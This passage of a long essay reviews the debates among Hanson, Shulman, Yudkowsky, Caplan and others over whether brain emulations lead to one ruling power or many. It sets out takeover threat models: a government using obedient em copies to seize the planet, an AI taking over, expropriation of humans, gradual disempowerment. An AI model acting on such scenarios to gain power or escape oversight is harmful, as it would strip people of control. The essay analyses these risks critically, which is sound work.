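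The more original part of Shulman's case is about how rivals could reach agreements. Two states that distrust each other could both benefit from a ban on dangerous technology, but each fears that the other will cheat and that foreign inspectors will steal its secrets. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. The inspectors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and both sides can check the information the inspectors receive. The inspectors may examine anything and anyone, but they can report only in public messages too short to hide a code. Each also has an independent way to alert the world to a violation. Afterward, the inspectors revert to their saved states and forget what they saw. More clans can join until the arrangement covers the whole world. Shulman thinks they would have a strong motive to join, because unrestrained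 competition could push all of them into risky changes to their own minds.

Shulman's argument depends on this treaty to get from large groups to one global order, but Hanson does not mention it in his reply. Hanson's doubts about sharing values on a large scale do not apply to the treaty, because the clans never have to share values. Each inspector only has to stay loyal to its own clan for one shift. Hanson's alternative, property and contracts, works well where a court can enforce them, but no court has authority over sovereign powers. His book describes a device similar to the treaty's in *Rules*, its chapter on law, where an isolated police copy searches someone's private data, reveals only whether it found a crime, and then ends.

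The treaty still has practical problems. Inspectors can examine only the computers they know about, and Hanson wrote in 1994 that even a world government might fail to stop secret copying. An inspector who forgets each shift could also miss a violation that shows up only over several months, unless the team keeps records, which could be stolen. Bostrom describes how a leader could beat a lie detector by ordering subordinates to cheat and then erasing her memory of the order. Governments could respond by testing officials continuously, but ideally they would start before anyone could make secret arrangements.

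The parties also have to agree on terms. Bostrom gives the example of two people who could make a dollar together but never do, because each insists on 60 cents. Digital minds might be able to make irrevocable commitments, which could make bargaining harsher. Whoever first commits to accepting no less than 99% of the gains leaves the others to choose between 1% and nothing, unless they have already committed to refusing unfair offers. If a deal is possible, Bostrom sees no clear reason why such bargaining would delay it for long. If no deal is possible, he thinks the powers may fight until one side wins, or fight indefinitely.

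United clans could make such a deal more easily, because each could promise on behalf of all its members and keep the promise. But the number of clans would still matter, since a thousand clans form 499,500 pairs that might distrust each other, while ten form only 45. Shulman's path is therefore much more plausible if competition first reduces the thousand clans to a handful.

Whether the result would be a singleton depends on the treaty's powers. Bostrom's definition requires an agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, so a treaty that members could leave at will would not qualify. One whose inspectors could find and stop every violation, including an attempt to leave, probably would. So would a world authority strong enough to break up every clan that grew too powerful. Neither would have to end economic competition. A treaty that banned only certain weapons and experiments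 could leave a thousand clans competing for work much as Hanson describes, under a single authority.

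## What the equilibrium takes for granted

A treaty between clans needs someone to enforce it, and so does every contract in the economy Hanson describes. A clan can lend to its members, sue its rivals and own shares in a firm only while something stops the strongest clan from taking what it wants.

### A world that has already settled

Economists say a market is in competitive equilibrium when anyone may enter it and nobody inside can gain by changing their price, quantity or method. Em wages reach equilibrium when one more copy would no longer earn back its costs. This equilibrium requires many sellers, secure property, and enough peace that underbidding a rival is more profitable than seizing his computers. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum 2017) identifies the core method of *The Age of Em* as applying current social science to the future, and most current social science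 studies people who live under working governments.

The equilibrium also depends on how the transition to ems unfolds. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, reported after a seminar that Hanson sets his baseline "modestly far" into the world after that transition. Shulman and Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that the decisive events come earlier. If the first project to make an em bought most of the world's computers, or its government seized the project and disarmed everyone else, the outcome could be just as stable as Hanson's, since nobody would gain by starting a rival firm that the ruler would shut down. We can't tell from supply and demand which of these outcomes the transition would lead to. Hanson assumes many owners from the start, so citing the book's equilibrium as evidence against a single ruler is circular.

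Hanson replies that he never offered the book as a forecast of everything. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, and less expertise on how likely that is. *Caplan on Age of Em* adds that the book is mainly about what happens once the obstacles to fast growth are gone. This is a good defense of the book, because doubts about a condition don't refute a conditional forecast. But the forecast can't show that its own condition will hold, so to argue against a singleton, Hanson needs separate reasons to think that many powers would survive the transition.

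One such reason is Hanson's historical argument that leads have shrunk because latecomers could copy farming and industry. But in the second chapter of *The Age of Em*, he says that ems would break the trend toward wider sharing. The gains would be more unequal than in recent transitions, because the descendants of a tiny fraction of humans would dominate. A thousand clans could still divide those gains, but the precedent is weaker if Hanson expects the transition to ems to depart from it.

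He had also conceded an exception in "Total Tech Wars", a November 2008 post. If one group suddenly made the last breakthrough in modeling brain cells when computers were already cheap enough to run ems for far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit".

### The 2008 dispute over war and property

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) expected self-interest to restrain the winners. In the comments, Shulman described what a government with a lead might do instead. In his scenario, the government controls a large share of the world's computers and develops ems in a project like the Manhattan Project. It scans only able and loyal people, then hands its server farms over to their copies. Some copies run military robots and others watch the population, so no rebellion can succeed. A foreign attack would still mean nuclear war. The remaining copies do billions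 of person-years of research, build new industries within days and extend the government's control to the rest of the planet.

Shulman thought that self-interest would not prevent this. A powerful group has selfish reasons to spare outsiders as long as it can trade with them or tax them. Those reasons disappear once the outsiders' labor is worth less than the cost of keeping them alive and their resources have better uses. The group would still have altruistic reasons to spare them, and Shulman expected most winners to start by disarming other people, killing only to stop a rival from developing ems. But he leaves out the property humans own. People with land and shares would still be worth trading with if taking their property cost more than buying it.

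Yudkowsky doubted that ems would put up with human owners for long. Hanson asked him whether he really could not imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. Shulman replied that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the expropriation and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. The Armenians of the Ottoman Empire and the Jews of Europe fit this pattern, though the victims in Darfur do not. Even if Shulman is right, we can't infer from this how often prosperous minorities become victims, and many have lived safely for generations.

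Humans could also lose everything without a massacre. If eight billion humans shared the world with a trillion ems, and a government divided all income equally per head, humans would receive about 0.8% of it. Each person would get roughly what it costs to run an em, which would be too little to buy food. Shulman noted that egalitarian redistribution is common in modern societies, and that most people would lack the skills to compete as ems even if uploading were free.

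For these reasons, he very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm. He thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. The head of such a firm would also have doubts about releasing ems, since his profits would be worth little if ems overturned the economy he could spend them in.

Hanson said these comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. The economist James Miller said yes. He imagined ten people on an island with limited food, each of whom lives until the food runs out. Any one of them might do best by killing the other nine. He argued that ten billion people in a universe with limited usable energy are in the same position if they care only about themselves and don't much value company.

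The island example depends on unequal strength, as some invented numbers show. If there is enough food to keep one person alive for 100 months, sharing gives each of the ten people 10 months, and a sole survivor gets all 100. A person who cares only about the average length of his own life gains by fighting if his chance of winning is above 10%. In a fight among ten equals, everyone's chance is 10%, so nobody gains. If one of them has a gun, his chance is higher, so he gains by fighting. Miller's example is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about the transition, when one group may be far ahead, than about a settled world of equals.

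The islanders also produce nothing, whereas ems would keep making more of almost everything. Hanson thinks growth must eventually stop, leaving a fixed stock of matter and energy to divide, but he expects that to happen long after the age of em. Shulman accepted part of Miller's argument. He would not be surprised if a secure elite, such as the top ten thousand party members in North Korea, kept the future's resources for itself.

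Hanson replied mainly that firms and nations would adopt ems to produce things more cheaply, as they adopt any technology that cuts costs, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war. He added that war is rare and becoming rarer. Miller answered that war is rare mostly because it isn't worthwhile, and that among the Yanomamö of Brazil, where it apparently is, more than a third of men die from warfare. Shulman thought peace was possible but would require either treaties backed by inspections or trust in the motives of whoever was ahead.

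Hanson is right that an em is not a weapon, but his own growth forecast makes ems unlike earlier ways of cutting costs. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a country six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival is about 2% larger. If both economies double every month, it is 64 times larger. A country with 64 times its rival's factories may not need a special weapon to dominate it. Hanson uses this advantage to argue that governments would remove obstacles to growth. Replying to Caplan in 2016, he asked whether the obstacles would last when removing them "might quickly allow a city or nation to dominate the world". He may have meant only the kind of dominance Britain once had. Still, governments that could see such an advantage would have reason to take control of it.

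### Whether expecting war brings it about

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that people can treat any big technology as a war, and that a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes it does. If each side thinks the other wants complete victory, neither will share technology or tolerate dissent at home. He accepted that a group with good evidence that others were preparing to fight might have to fight too, but he wanted those who discuss the danger to avoid creating it. He also asked what made ems different from other big technologies, most of which spread within "systems of peace and property".

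A simple game shows how this could work. Two projects each decide whether to trade or to arm, and these invented payoffs are for the first project:

| First project's choice | Rival trades | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 10 | 0 |
| Arm | 8 | 4 |

A project does best to trade if its rival trades and to arm if its rival arms, so peace and an arms race are both stable. With these numbers, the first project should trade only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Hanson's economics describes life after both projects have chosen to trade.

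Yudkowsky replied that beliefs matter this much only under certain conditions. In the first of his three cases, technology advances so smoothly that nobody can take over even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, one project will pull ahead unless the projects share what they learn, so expecting a fight can cause one. In the third, where he placed AI, sharing doesn't help because whoever makes the next discovery can take over anyway. For an AI that did not care about humans, he valued trading at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000. If 1,000 replaces the 8 in the table, trading is never the better choice, however peaceful the rival is. Hanson said that claiming one technology was so unlike all others required a very good additional argument, which he had not yet seen.

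Miller thought Hanson and Yudkowsky might be talking about different periods, Hanson about the time after the first ems and Yudkowsky about the time after an intelligence explosion. They could both be right if the explosion came long after the first ems. This doesn't settle the argument with Shulman, because in his scenario a government takes over using only ems.

Hanson also warned that people are too quick to see technology as war. Governments have wasted money on many projects because they thought their region had to win some race, and they overestimate the advantage of being first. That is a good reason for a government not to nationalize an em project, but it is also evidence that one might, since a government that exaggerates the value of winning is more likely to seize the leading project.

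### Caplan's ten objections

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument and still found the book's reasoning weak. Caplan listed ten faults in *What's Wrong in The Age of Em*. Six of them are mostly about language and emphasis:

| Caplan's objection | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Hanson says he avoids the philosophy of mind, but treats ems as people and nearly ignores humans. | Other wording would be unreadable, and little happens to humans in the em era. |
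| 2. He exaggerates how much people have changed. Shakespeare's characters still seem credible. | This is a tiny point in the introduction. |
| 3. Humans who own most of the wealth are not "marginalized". | Audiences mind losing their place at the center of the action, even as owners. |
| 4. Income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. | The book explains which kind of conservatism it means. |
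| 5. Robots would "dominate" humans only as workers "dominate" shareholders. | The same as for the third. |
| 7. Nobody is comforted to hear that subsistence wages are historically normal. | The comparison is worth knowing, but he did not mean it as reassurance. |

The first objection matters more than Hanson allows. In a rejoinder, Caplan (2016) pointed out that on Hanson's account humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight, and asked what would happen to their politics, their religion and the number of children they have. Humans also own everything and run every government when the first em is created, so they would decide what happens next, yet the book says little about them.

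The other four objections concern docile workers (6), the use of pain (8), monthly doubling (9) and the safety of human property (10).

### Docile workers and slaves

Caplan expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson replies that submission and working hours have varied widely among people who were still recognizably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week. He says the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not robot-like. But many of those people set their own goals and own much of what they produce, and someone choosing a template for a million clerks might look for different qualities.

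Caplan (2016) argues that the whole analysis depends on who gets copied, and that there is no standard academic theory of that. He guessed that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson re-tallied the same verdicts, excluded four he thought were misreadings or beside the point, and counted 12 errors in 19 claims, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Scores given by two interested parties to a few pages can't establish how accurate the book is, but they do show how much of the disagreement comes from one premise.

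Caplan (2016) also thinks most ems would in effect be slaves. Few humans would regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose which brains to copy, and could pick docile ones that would not rebel. They would also choose what each copy woke up to. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they produced, and then demand the same from every other copy on pain of torture.

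In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that the first scans destroy the brain, so the first ems must come from volunteers who expect decent treatment, unless someone kills people against their will. He also doubts that people would deny ems all sympathy, citing a survey of what makes a creature seem human-like. He says Caplan's view needs a large extra factor that the survey did not find.

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* reviews the economics of slavery. Owners used constant threats for work such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. When a job needed judgment, they usually gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned. Hanson concludes that debt would motivate most ems about as well as slavery, and that neither employers nor slave buyers have especially valued docility. He also says slaves were usually a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire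 and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) objects that some statements in the review are wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved.

Low wages also leave little for a slave owner to take. Suppose an em earns $110 a day and costs $105 to run and train. An owner who took her wages and paid her costs would gain $5 a day, but would lose money if resentment made her 5% less productive. If fear made her 20% more productive, he would gain $27 a day. So the argument depends on whether terror improves complex work. Caplan's example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and quickly built a bomb. But they also had secrets from the Manhattan Project, so their speed is poor evidence that fear improves such work.

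Caplan has a better argument about information. Threats are wasteful when an owner doesn't know what each worker can do, because killing everyone below the 90th percentile loses him nine-tenths of his workers. With ems, he could learn what each worker can do from its copies. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, saw a practical difficulty. If a human owner checks on his ems once a day, those running at a thousand times human speed work for nearly three subjective years between checks, like sailors on the longest voyages of earlier centuries. The owner could appoint fast ems as overseers, but the overseers would then be in control.

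Docility also affects who holds power. Caplan concludes that robot-like ems would leave humans in charge, while human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met. But Shulman had already argued in 2008 that if ems are obedient enough to protect their owners' wealth, a government can use them to conquer the world. Hanson therefore needs ems who are too independent for anyone to command by the billion, but law-abiding enough to leave human property alone. Many people today are both, though they live under established courts and police.

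### How safe human property would be

Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans would live like retirees. People don't rob today's retirees, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. Ems might refrain from robbing humans for the same reasons if the two groups shared institutions, which Hanson recommends.

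Caplan's tenth objection is that ems would have many chances to change their minds. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates a risk of around 40% per calendar year. That figure assumes about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39%. At a thousand times human speed, a year contains 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk is 18%. If a generation lasts a century, because working ems can stay in their jobs that long, the risk is 5%. The 0.5% is invented, and all these figures assume that risk grows with the time ems experience. Even so, a small risk per em generation adds up quickly over calendar years.

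Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen to humans after the year or two his book covers. Caplan then asked whether his own argument was wrong, and if so why. Hanson did not dispute the calculation in his published reply. Ems could rob every human and remain divided among a thousand clans, so the theft would not by itself create a singleton. But it would show that the strong do not always respect the property of the weak, which would give small clans reason to worry.

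### Monthly doubling

Caplan objects most strongly to the forecast that the economy will double every month. Hanson supports it partly by arguing that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Caplan says hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent such growth in practice, including zoning, natural resources, and any essential task that ems do badly and slow humans must do for them. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Even assuming ems exist, he considers a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling generous.

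Hanson answered that a skeptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles each time. Caplan replied that faster growth means overcoming more obstacles in less time, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. Yudkowsky asked in a comment which part of the economy no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan's list of bottlenecks makes a smooth monthly doubling hard to believe, but putting the odds at one in a million is far too confident when growth has jumped this sharply at least twice before.

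If Caplan is right about growth, the book's most dramatic forecast is wrong, but a takeover is also less likely. A six-month lead would put the leader a few percent ahead instead of 64 times ahead, and rivals would have years to catch up. Governments would also have time to regulate, though Hanson doubts they could do it well.

### Bans, black markets and insurance

Hanson considers laws that ban robots, or that allow only those created with enough wealth to live in leisure. He wrote that without "global and draconian enforcement", the profits from cheap robots would quickly create a huge black market. Modest enforcement would change the robots' legal status more than their number. They might be illegal workers, slaves, free minds who face eviction if they can't pay for their hardware, or debtors who face repossession. *The Age of Em* adds that weak attempts at global control favor those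 best able to evade them.

This is convincing for a few ems on a hidden server, but a black market could hardly hide the cities Hanson describes, which draw in rivers of iced water and send up clouds of hot air. An em economy of that size needs at least one government that permits it. A ban may need worldwide enforcement, but a single government can seize the leading project inside its borders.

Hanson also has a proposal for people who would lose their jobs, which he calls the most obviously helpful policy response to advanced AI. It doesn't depend on whether the machines are ems. It starts by precisely defining a mass job loss event, such as the proportion of people in the labor force falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, before a set date. A fund then buys a worldwide mix of stocks, bonds and real estate, and splits each share into two tickets, one that becomes the share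 if the event happens and one that becomes the share if it doesn't.

Suppose a $100 share in a fund is split into two tickets, one that pays out the share if machines take most jobs by a set date and another that pays it out if they don't. If the first ticket is priced at $4, a worker can buy it and own $100 of assets if machines do take most jobs. An investor who thinks this unlikely can buy the other for $96 and make $4 if he is right. The assets are already in the fund, so no insurance company has to promise more than it owns. The prices also give a public estimate of the danger. As the date approaches, workers switch to tickets with later dates.

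Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. But that premium would pay out only $30,000 of assets, or one year's pay. Insuring twenty years' pay would cost $6,000 a year, which few people earning that wage could afford. The $300 policy would be enough if the assets rose sharply in value after the wage was lost, as they would in an economy that doubled every month.

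The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson replied that the harm to society would be smaller if more people had insurance. That is plausible, since people with assets have more reason to defend property rights. But the insurance pays only if courts still enforce it after most people have lost their jobs, so it can't protect anyone if property rights collapse.

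## Whether a world without a controller is worth wanting

A reader can believe Hanson's forecast, including that courts keep working and humans keep their property, and still think the world it describes would be bad. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, comes close to this position. Hanson notes in his reply that Alexander accepts nearly all the book's claims about what cheap ems would lead to. Alexander doubts that ems will come first, and he dislikes the civilization that would follow if they did.

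Hanson's arguments against a takeover don't answer that second complaint. If many powers survive and none controls the rest, nobody can stop a change that makes all of them worse off.

### Contented workers and strange descendants

Hanson judges em lives by how they would feel to the ems. Their wages barely cover the hardware they run on, but their poverty doesn't bring hunger, dirt or disease, because a virtual feast or penthouse costs almost nothing. Few ems are out of work, and employers copy people who enjoy working hard.

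Alexander concedes that a utilitarian would find this hard to dispute, but he points out that the people in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented society, also have plenty of food, little crime and full employment. He thinks human values are more complicated than that. Hanson suspects that Alexander sees value only in leisure, sex and idle thoughts, and finds this odd because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays. Hanson says most of the people we celebrate are workaholics, so he can't believe that similar ems would have worthless lives.

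That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks constant work makes a life worthless. But employers choose whom to copy, and they could probably find a few contented workers for almost any arrangement, including one that nearly everyone else would refuse. The ems' contentment is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement is good.

Hanson also argues that every era would have found its descendants strange. In a passage of the book that Alexander quotes, Hanson writes that em lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' from foragers'. In a 2012 comment on the paper "Intelligence Explosion", he argued that faster change gives older generations more reason to dislike the values of their more powerful successors. He applied the argument to AI in general in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he wrote that people must free their artificial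 descendants to adapt and to choose what they become.

Alexander agrees that traditional ancestors would look at the present with horror, but he doesn't think this obliges him to approve of every possible future. He suspects that people who say they would approve are imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. He would defend his values even though he admits they are arbitrary. Hanson's history shows that later people often didn't share their ancestors' horror, but they aren't neutral judges, because they hold the values their ancestors objected to.

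How far human values can drift is partly a factual question. In a conversation Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a participant named Katja suggests that core values such as happiness have changed little, perhaps because humans are a particular kind of biological creature. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness and that anthropology shows human values are highly plastic. If Katja is right, ems would keep some values we recognize as long as they kept human brains.

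### Minds edited for work

Bostrom had warned about this in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). In a message that Michael Wilson (2004) quotes, he said the essay was about how some "upward" evolutionary trajectories could lead to dystopian outcomes. He argues that selection could remove consciousness and enjoyment if they give no competitive advantage. A lead of just 3% was enough for Ann's clan to take every client. If enjoyment used 3% of an em's hardware, a version without it would have about the same lead.

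Humans have so far kept many tastes that don't help them leave more descendants. Bostrom (2009) explains that our species is not in evolutionary equilibrium, because biological evolution takes many generations to change how people behave. This delay would protect ems' tastes much less, because an employer could compare two versions of a worker in an afternoon and make a million copies of the cheaper one.

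No one knows whether anyone could remove consciousness from a mind and leave its abilities intact. But if someone did, employers would not notice the loss, because they would choose between ems by how well they worked.

Alexander asks why competition would leave ems recognizably human. Hanson allows for a limited set of tweaks to em minds, including ones that reduce sexual desire. Alexander says doctors can already do that with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil, and he expects the em version within about ten minutes of the first ems. Employers could add the effects of a stimulant without the harm to the body, so that workers could not let their minds wander. A boss might also control the part of an em's mind that produces pleasure, which Alexander considers more degrading than ordinary slavery.

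He sees this leading to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with software. Banks that exist to increase their own value replace the human shareholders, and trucks carrying raw materials replace the cars that families used to buy. Every step is profitable, and the economy keeps growing even though it no longer serves anyone.

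Hanson thinks Alexander underestimates how well human minds already work. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, and workers who attend to relationships often outperform those who attend only to their tasks. All these traits survived earlier rounds of competition, so Hanson expects em makers to try repairing and reusing them before discarding them.

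This argument is persuasive about a manager with a long career, but much less so about the short-lived spurs that do most of the work. A spur has no need to keep up a marriage or look for next year's opportunities, so an employer could edit the spurs and leave the longer-lived original alone. A commenter under Hanson's reply added that a tweak has to work on only one em for that em's copies to take over an industry. If the copies paid 5% of their wages to the researchers who found the tweak, many people would look for such tweaks. Hanson says he is describing the early em era and offers no long-term assurances, so most of Bostrom's worry remains unanswered.

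### Colonists who spend everything on speed

Hanson himself worked out one of the bleakest examples of unrestrained competition. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes how colonists would behave after a long, uncoordinated expansion into space. Ships, which he calls seeds, land at "oases" such as stars and build colonies, which launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first.

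Let R be the resources a colony has when it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. At the front of the expansion, where the oases are still empty, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C · A)

A colony can spread faster by launching earlier, which lowers R, or by building faster seeds, which raises C, but either choice means it founds fewer new colonies. If some colonists at the front could keep G above 1, they could trade the surplus for more speed, pull ahead, and become the new front. This continues until the front moves at the highest speed that keeps G at 1. At that speed, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony. When Hanson lets colonies choose how to divide their resources, they put everything into growth until a certain date and then spend all their capital on seeds.

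The model doesn't include comfort, but colonists who spent half their resources on living well would launch half as many seeds, and G would be 0.5. After ten generations at the front, they would have about a thousandth of their original numbers. They could keep their numbers up only by traveling more slowly, which would leave them behind the front.

The result depends on colonization taking many generations. Colonists who spent just 1% on comfort would lose 99% of their numbers over 500 generations, but only 5% over five. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's model with long-range colonization on this point. Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection a long time to work, while long-range settlers travel much farther at each step and so go through few generations.

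Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and he concludes from his model that a wave of colonists could pass through a region and leave large amounts of resources untouched. In a mailing-list exchange that year, Wei Dai, whom Hanson thanks in the paper, asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long. Despite the word "burning", colonists who value happiness could also be patient. They could race as hard as everyone else and enjoy themselves when there is nothing left to claim, if their values last that long.

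Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". He thinks it would be very hard to enforce property rights against seeds traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Any agreement would therefore have to be made before the colonists left.

### Yudkowsky's case for a single order

In "Singletons Rule OK", his 2008 reply to Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent" and used Hanson's own model to argue against it. He argued that agents who can all attack one another would spend huge amounts of energy on defense and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights covering the universe, they would also race to burn the cosmic commons, and most would end up as little more than machines for seizing resources.

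He was also thinking of cruelty. A future that really prohibits slavery or child abuse needs some way to stop people from doing certain things with their own computers. Otherwise a sadist who owned a distant star could torture an enormous number of captive minds and fight off anyone who came to rescue them.

Yudkowsky's singleton need not be a dictator. It could be a world federation with its own military, or something like an operating system for the galaxy that its inhabitants could change with an 80% vote. It might never tell anyone how to live. If no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want uploaded people to set up a constitution under majority control, so that their descendants never had to race one another.

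One commenter thought a hundred concerned neighbors could deal with the sadist by pointing their weapons at him. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing. Shulman added that punishment uses up resources, so highly competitive neighbors would not bother with it. The commenter answered that they could make up for this by taking the sadist's property, and that a healthy society can check roughly what its members use their resources for. Mutual policing of this kind is a real alternative to a central ruler, but neighbors who all inspect one another and enforce the same code are close to one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. It isn't obvious that someone who defends a world of many powers should object to them.

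Hanson replied that people might well want a singleton if they could choose which kind, but he worried more about the war it might take to create one. An AI project that announced a plan to take over the world sounded to him like a declaration of total war, and he thought the announcement could provoke serious conflict even if no AI could carry out the plan. Yudkowsky protested that he cooperated with the rest of the world every time he went to a supermarket, and that his project had not stabbed anyone. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI were correct, he might join the coalition himself.

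The two men therefore differed less in their values than in their slogans. Hanson objects mainly to conquest, and his objection is much weaker against a treaty, such as the one Shulman proposed for superorganisms.

### What a single ruler could do wrong

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited the historian Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The commenter thought that giving the power to a group would not help, because everyone would then struggle to control the group, and that whoever wrote the first constitution might prefer to be king. The commenter would accept contending powers, even with many casualties, because they leave some chance of freedom later, whereas a tyrant with complete control over matter and AI might never fall.

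Yudkowsky answered that Acton was describing humans and that an AI need not share their weakness for power, though he granted that trusting the people who set it up was a harder problem. His answer addresses the risk that power would corrupt the AI, but not the risk that someone would take control of it for their own ends. The people who build the AI still have the human weakness for power, and an incorruptible AI would be very valuable to whoever gets to set its goals.

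Bryan Caplan warned in a 2008 Econlib post that uniting the world against threats to humanity could be more dangerous than the threats, because it might lead to totalitarianism. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. A Cato Institute essay against world government emphasizes that nobody could escape such a government's policies by moving. In Hanson's world an unhappy em could at least look for another city, though the journey might feel very long to an em that thinks a thousand times faster than a human.

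In later writing, Hanson has worried less about a machine that seizes power than about a government that people choose. He thinks a world government is fairly likely eventually, because humans seem so eager to decide their future together. It might rot, prevent anyone from colonizing the universe, or destroy the civilization it governs. He illustrates this last danger with a person whose mood changes every month, who needs about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal one to reach the age of 83. A reader calculated that a world government with the suicide rate of individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 a year, would have a 98.7% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

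Other readers objected that war between nations is the most likely way for humanity to destroy itself, and that a world government would remove this danger. Having many powers is safer than having one only if the others can survive when one of them goes mad. Ancient empires could, but it is less clear that states with nuclear weapons can.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers what would happen if a world government worked well. He has long promoted "futarchy", a system in which people choose measurable goals and decision markets choose the policies. A futarchy with a sacred long-term goal might prevent civilization from collapsing and get humanity to the stars. But one that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at suppressing rivals while its comfortable population shrank toward extinction.

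The post also poses a problem for Hanson's case against a single power, which relies partly on large organizations running badly. He expects decision markets, which his ems also use, to make such organizations easier to run. That would allow bigger firms, bigger alliances and perhaps a world government.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab in San Francisco who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying. Teslo found this way of thinking common there, and she objects that even the optimistic versions of this future leave little room for people to govern themselves.

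### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no ruler appears. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition is enough to cause this, without a plot by the machines or a sudden jump in their abilities. The paper says economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably satisfied.

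AI could remove the second reason and weaken the first. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines do the work, most people lose the income they spend. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits lobbying for rules that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues cite *The Age of Em* for one of the machines' advantages, that owners can copy a trained worker.

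"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but steadily lose influence over the economy. If human income grew by 10% a year in an economy growing by 30%, people would be 2.6 times richer after a decade, but their share of all income would have fallen by about four-fifths. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Hanson's comfortable human retirees are relatively disempowered, and they would become absolutely disempowered if ems expropriated them or the price of land rose faster than their investments.

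Having many rival powers does not prevent this, since rivalry drives the process. A single ruler would not necessarily prevent it either, because a ruler with enough machine workers and soldiers could also do without people.

The usual reply is that people can own shares in the AI economy and governments can tax it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough critical notes, nevertheless accepts the paper's point that cultures have so far evolved within limits that keep humans economically productive, and therefore alive, and that those limits disappear when human labor becomes obsolete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. But people who are losing their incomes might interrupt it while they still have votes and armies. By October 2026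 the idea had reached the national news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

Hanson does not appear to have published a direct reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, but his earlier writing suggests what he might say. In 2023 he argued that the future was never going to share our values, with or without AI. He wrote that human cultures are very malleable and change about as fast as the economy, which he expects to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. Even our biological descendants would then soon be strangers to us. He also thought a change that involved the whole world was more likely to respect the property of obsolete humans than a takeover by one AI, though he called such respect far from assured.

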